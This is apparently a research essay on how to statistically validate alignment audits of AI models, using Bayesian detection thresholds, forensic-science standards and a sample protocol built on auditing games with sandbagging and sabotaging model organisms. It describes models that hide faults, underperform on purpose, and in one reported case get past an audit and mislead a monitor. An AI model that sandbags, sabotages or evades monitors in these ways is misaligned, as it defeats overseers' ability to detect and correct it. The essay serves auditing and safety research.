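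The credences would have to concern events that people can check within a reasonable time. If a developer gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and none follows, the outcome hardly distinguishes that estimate from one of 5%. It would be better for the developer to estimate the probability that somebody documents an unauthorised break-in by the model within a year of its release. Such events are more common, and outsiders can agree on whether one has happened.

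Pooling the entries of several developers would help because each has few models. Suppose a developer registers six models and gives each a 2% chance of a serious incident within a year. If the credences are accurate and the outcomes independent, there is still an 11% chance of at least one incident, so a single incident would prove little. If ten developers did the same, they should expect about 1.2 incidents among their 60 models. There would be only a 3% chance of four or more, so that many would suggest the developers had been overconfident as a group.

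However, the outcomes may not be independent. All four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner, so four entries in a register could reflect a single configuration error.

A register could also discourage developers from looking for problems, since those that search hardest will tend to report the most incidents and one that never checks its transcripts would report none. If the register also recorded how extensive each search was, readers could partly adjust for this.

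## How much evidence would justify relying on an audit

The same record of correct verdicts can be strong enough to justify relying on an audit for one decision but far too weak for another. The evidence a developer needs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and on whether other safeguards would limit the harm if the audit missed a fault. Holding back a sound chatbot for a few weeks would lose the developer money and customers, while releasing a model that sabotages safety research could do lasting damage.

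### From costs to a required detection rate

Let *H* be the harm from deploying a faulty model and *C* the cost of holding back a clean one. If a model that has passed its audit still has a probability *p* of being faulty, releasing it has an expected cost of *pH*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Releasing the model is the cheaper choice when *p* is below a limit *t*:

*t* = *C*/(*C* + *H*)

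If the harm *H* is 99 times the loss from holding back a clean model, *t* is 1%, and if it is 999 times that loss, *t* is 0.1%. Nobody can measure *H* precisely, but any developer who releases a model acts as if the ratio of *H* to that loss were below some figure.

Bayes' rule then gives the detection rate the audit needs. With a base rate π, a detection rate *s* and a false-positive rate *f*, the probability that a model is faulty after a clean verdict is π(1 − *s*)/[π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)]. Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *s* gives:

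*s* = 1 − *t*(1 − π)(1 − *f*)/(π(1 − *t*))

With a base rate of 10%, a false-positive rate of 20% and a limit of 1%, the audit may miss at most 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8/(0.1 × 0.99), or 7.3%, of faulty models. It therefore needs a detection rate of at least 92.7%. To show that rate with 95% confidence, it must be tested on 40 faulty models and detect all of them. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, keeping the false-positive rate at 20%.

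| Base rate | Detection rate needed for *t* = 1% | Faulty models, no misses | Detection rate needed for *t* = 0.1% | Faulty models, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | No audit needed | 0 | 92.1% | 37 |
| **10%** | 92.7% | 40 | 99.3% | 415 |
| **25%** | 97.6% | 123 | 99.8% | 1,246 |
| **50%** | 99.2% | 370 | 99.9% | 3,740 |

A limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many faulty models. The base rate matters nearly as much, so two people who agree on the harm and the mathematics but not on the base rate can disagree about whether 40 or 370 models would be enough. The false-positive rate has little effect on the required detection rate, which falls only from 92.7% to 91.4% if the auditor flags 5% of clean models instead of 20%. But it greatly affects the developer's costs, because an audit that flags 20% of clean models will delay one sound release in five.

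### When the audit is one of several safeguards

Monitoring, restricted access and gradual release all reduce the harm a missed fault can do. Suppose a missed fault would otherwise do 999 times as much harm as holding back a clean model, and these safeguards prevent 90% of it. The ratio falls to about 100, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and the number of faulty models needed falls from 415 to about 40. A developer will often find it easier to add a good safeguard than to run ten times as many games.

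The other safeguards would have to prevent 90% of the harm from faulty models that pass the audit, and these models may be unusually good at evading those safeguards too. If the safeguards prevented only half of that harm, the developer would need 207 faulty test models. Claude Mythos 5, for example, got past Anthropic's audit and also misled a monitor that the company later ran on the transcript.

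### What a full validation would cost

Taylor and colleagues allowed their blue team 48 person-hours per model in the final sandbagging game, across both phases. At that pace, auditing 59 faulty and 59 clean models would take 5,664 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person. If the auditors made no mistakes, the result would show a detection rate of at least 95% and a false-positive rate of at most 5%. At the pace of the overt-saboteur game, the same audits would take 47 hours, but a developer can use that estimate only if its real audits are that quick.

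Building the models could take more work than auditing them. In the comments on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks estimated that the model with the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and guessed that he could now make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. At that rate, 59 faulty models would take one person between 7 and 15 years. Standard recipes like those of Sheshadri and colleagues would take less work per model but produce less varied faults. Several developers could share the work of building a suite if they kept the answers secret.

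Automated auditors would reduce the auditing hours. They can also replay a game, so a developer could retest its audit after every change to the auditing agent. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic already uses its agents to help audit its frontier models, so testing the agents would test part of the real procedure. As long as a person reviews the agents' findings, the validation has to include that person's review, which at Bowman's pace would add only about a week for the whole suite.

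Automation does not reduce the number of different faults the red team has to build. Fabien Roger, who worked on the overt-saboteur game, expects an auditing method's success rate against any one deliberately faulty model to be close to either 0% or 100%. If he is right, the detection rate is roughly the share of faults the method can find at all, and the developer should spend its money on new kinds of faulty model instead of repeated runs on the same ones.

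Release schedules also limit the time available for an audit. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026 that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, suggests that they often need at least 20. With so little time, auditors have to validate their methods before the new model is ready. The games should also impose the deadlines that auditors face in practice, because a detection rate from 20-day audits is a poor guide to what the same people would catch in four days.

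### The standard for forensic evidence

Forensic examiners also give verdicts that nobody can check in most real cases. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) accepted only "black-box" studies as evidence that a method based on human judgement, such as fingerprint comparison, is scientifically valid. In these studies, many examiners judge many samples whose true source the organisers know. One FBI study of this kind used 169 examiners and 744 pairs of fingerprints.

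PCAST rejected experience as a substitute for empirical evidence of accuracy. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. This assumed that the bureau had discovered every mistake. A developer would make the same error if it concluded that its audits rarely miss anything because it knew of few incidents.

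According to PCAST, a validation study should use many examiners and a large, representative set of samples, keep the examiners blind, and fix its plan in advance. The organisers should have no stake in the outcome and should publish the data, and separate groups should reach similar results. The sandbagging and overt-saboteur games would not meet this standard, though they were not meant to. The sandbagging game was blind, set its winning conditions beforehand and published its models and transcripts, but it had one blue team and ten models. In the overt-saboteur game, a company tested its own audit with one of its own auditors.

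PCAST did not set a maximum error rate. It accepted fingerprint analysis even though the upper bounds on the false-positive rate were 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another. It did not accept matching bullets to particular guns, despite an upper bound of 1 in 46, because only one well-designed study existed and nobody had shown that the result was reproducible. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) explained that the acceptable error rate depends on context, which is the role *t* plays for an audit.

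The addendum also shows how much a test's design can distort its results. In some firearms studies, the correct source was always among the samples, and examiners could use this to narrow down the answer. These studies underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. An auditing game gives a similar hint if the auditors know that one model in each pair is faulty, though nobody has measured how much this helps them.

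Some forensic scientists objected that physicians also act on experience when no study is available. PCAST replied that physicians act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit. This reply applies to AI developers too, since most of the people a faulty model could harm have not agreed to rely on the developer's judgement. A committee of fingerprint specialists objected that black-box studies would take money from research into objective methods. PCAST agreed that a field might do better to abandon a subjective method and develop an objective one, but did not accept that it could keep offering the untested method as evidence in the meantime. Interpretability researchers could also argue for improving their tools before testing today's audits, but under PCAST's condition nobody could rely on those audits until they were tested.

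The requirement for representative samples is the hardest one for alignment researchers to meet, because they can't collect as many real misaligned models as they need, the way forensic researchers can with real fingerprints of known origin.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

For the worst outcomes, a developer might want a limit far below 0.1%. Aviation engineers faced this problem with flight-control software, where a common target was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that none of the statistical methods they examined could avoid testing on this scale.

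Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if engineers start with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. Likewise, if all detection rates seemed equally likely beforehand, an auditor who has caught 59 faulty models in a row has a 60/119, or 50.4%, chance of catching the next 59 as well.

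To meet a limit of one in a million, an audit would have to catch about 416,000 faulty models without a miss, assuming a base rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 20%. If the base rate were only one in 10,000, about 370 would be enough, which is at least imaginable. But most of the assurance would then come from the low base rate, which auditing games do not measure.

A developer might hope to reach a failure rate of one in a million by combining two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand times. Butler and Finelli considered a software version of this strategy, in which separate teams write programs to do the same job. They found that experiments could not establish that the programs would fail independently at such low rates, because checking how often they fail together takes as much testing as checking one extremely reliable program. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining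 different kinds of evidence would let engineers validate somewhat higher reliability, but not enough to solve the problem. A developer can instead claim less for its safeguards, or limit what a model can do so that a missed fault causes less harm.

### A sample protocol

It is feasible to validate an audit for less demanding decisions. For example, a developer that accepts a 1% risk after a clean verdict could validate its audit with the numbers below. Most of these numbers are choices, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the rest.

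| Part of the protocol | Sample value | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest acceptable risk after a pass** | 1% | Choice, based on the costs of each mistake |
| **Base rate** | 10% | Choice, since no game measures it |
| **Highest acceptable false-positive rate** | 20% | Choice |
| **Confidence in each bound** | 95% | Choice, following convention |
| **Lowest acceptable detection rate** | 92.7% | Calculated from the risk, base rate and false-positive rate |
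| **Training methods for faulty models** | 3 | Choice, limited by cost |
| **Faulty models for each training method** | 64, with at most 1 missed | Allowing one miss is a choice; 64 is calculated |
| **Clean controls** | 60, with at most 6 flagged | 60 is a choice; 6 is calculated |

Before the game, the developer fixes the whole auditing procedure, including the people, tools, instructions and time limit. The people who prepare an automated auditor should not know which faults it will face. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks warns that a researcher who knows that one test model sabotages the training of its successor might unintentionally write instructions that nudge the auditor towards that idea.

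The red team draws 64 faults at random from a longer list and uses all three training methods to produce a separate model with each fault, which makes 192 faulty models. Each method is then tested on 64 different faults, and the bound applies to the faults on the list. One training method should be good at removing obvious signs of a fault. For example, Taylor and Bloom describe a sandbagging model called Willow that was not ready in time for their game. Its makers trained it to imitate a model told to underperform, then used reinforcement learning to remove the most obvious clues.

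The red team must also show that each fault is real. In the 2025 game, sandbagging models had to show a statistically significant improvement over 100 samples when the red team supplied the password. The clean controls receive matching training without the fault, and half of them also have distractor behaviours.

Three blue teams divide the models so that no team sees the same fault twice, and nobody tells them what share of the models is faulty. Ideally, they would not even know they were being tested. PCAST recommends slipping test samples into examiners' ordinary work, as US airport security does when it sends hidden weapons through its checkpoints. For alignment audits, the test models would have to be built from the same family as the developer's real candidates, or the auditors would recognise them.

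The auditors give each model a credence, assuming the 10% base rate, and any credence of 1% or more counts as a flag. The organisers grade the credences with the logarithmic score, weighting the results as if 10% of the models were faulty. The 1% cut-off is demanding. Bowman gave the benign models in the overt-saboteur game credences below 50%, and Treutlein and colleagues note that a real audit would have followed up the warning signs in those models. Under the protocol, such a model would count as clean only if the follow-up brought the credence below 1%.

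An audit standard also needs a rule for counting inconclusive verdicts. PCAST gives the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results, ten false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Its false-positive rate is 1% if the inconclusive results are included, but every definite answer is wrong. In an audit, an inconclusive verdict should count as a flag if the developer would hold the model back because of it, and as a pass if the developer would release the model anyway.

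The developer reports the bounds for all three training methods and relies on the lowest, so all three have to meet the standard. An auditor with a true detection rate of 99% would meet it for one method 87% of the time but for all three only about 65% of the time. The bounds on detection and false positives can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

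Auditing the 252 models would take about 12,100 hours at the pace of the sandbagging game, or about 100 hours at the pace of the overt-saboteur game. The developer should repeat the validation after any substantial change to the audit, and probably when its new models are much more capable than those in the suite.

Finding organisers without a stake in the result may be difficult. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs access to their models. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have worked with the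 companies at some point. PCAST's requirement for separate studies by different groups would partly compensate for this, because different organisers are less likely to share interests.

### What the present games can justify

Marks believes alignment auditing can become a quantitative science, in which researchers build tools that raise an auditing agent's success rate on standard test models. For example, they would judge a tool that compares two versions of a model by whether it helps the agent discover that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave well beyond coding. He acknowledges that this depends on better test models than researchers have now.

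Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that important science produces new concepts that existing metrics cannot capture, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. Marks agreed about bad metrics but asked for arguments against this one. In the same discussion, Greenblatt offered one such argument, that the test models might not resemble the misalignment that concerns him most. One reason is that current AI systems are bad at hiding secret aims, so auditors can catch them by testing their behaviour.

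Another commenter distinguished between a metric that guides research today and one that will still work when AI systems pose a serious risk. Marks's proposal is much more convincing for guiding research. Researchers choosing between two tools need to know only which does better on relevant models, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the audit misses the faults that matter, because even the better tool may still miss most of them.

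Taylor and Bloom more modestly describe the value of their sandbagging game as "qualitative stress-testing and surfacing failure modes". A small game is well suited to this because one example can prove that a method is fallible. The blue team learned from a single model with a habit of double negatives that deception probes can raise false alarms, and developers can improve their probes without knowing how common the problem is. But a developer can't conclude from a list of known weaknesses that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer who releases a model because it passed an audit is assuming a miss rate, whether or not anyone has measured it.

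Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt saboteurs. They also caution that some of their techniques for drawing out confessions may work only on models trained the way theirs were, although the auditor also found openly destructive actions. The narrow claim was still worth testing, because if the audit had missed saboteurs that had not learned to hide, nobody should have trusted it with harder cases.

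A success in the game justifies only limited reliance on the audit. If 10% of models are faulty, a developer with no audit should release a model only if the harm from releasing a faulty one is less than nine times the harm from holding back a clean one. Suppose an audit detects 37% of faulty models, the minimum that the game guarantees, and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. A clean verdict from that audit raises the threshold from nine times to about 11. The sabotage in the transcripts is a reason to trust the audit more than the count suggests, but only for overt sabotage.

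A more sceptical view is that no error rate measured on artificial models is enough on its own to justify a release. One commenter on Marks's post would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if the audit had found every planted problem, because a capable system might exploit any remaining blind spots. Marks has a related worry that researchers who validate their methods only on model organisms will develop methods that do not work on other models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make evaluation results informative about untested situations.

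Defenders of error rates can reply that the alternatives are worse. A developer that doesn't measure its audit's accuracy has to rely on the auditors' experience, which PCAST found inadequate even for examiners who had handled millions of fingerprints. Defenders can also argue that a hard enough auditing game might provide a lower bound on performance against real faults. These replies show that a developer needs measured error rates, but not that the rates are sufficient, so a sceptic can accept both.

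How much a developer can rely on an audit's measured rates depends on the fault. For flattery, organisers can check whether an audit that works on artificially flattering models also catches a naturally flattering one, such as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. If it does, the developer could reasonably base most of the decision on those rates. For deliberate, well-hidden sabotage, organisers have no confirmed natural case to check against. Even if the audit had an excellent record on artificial saboteurs, the developer would still need safeguards that work if it has missed a real one.
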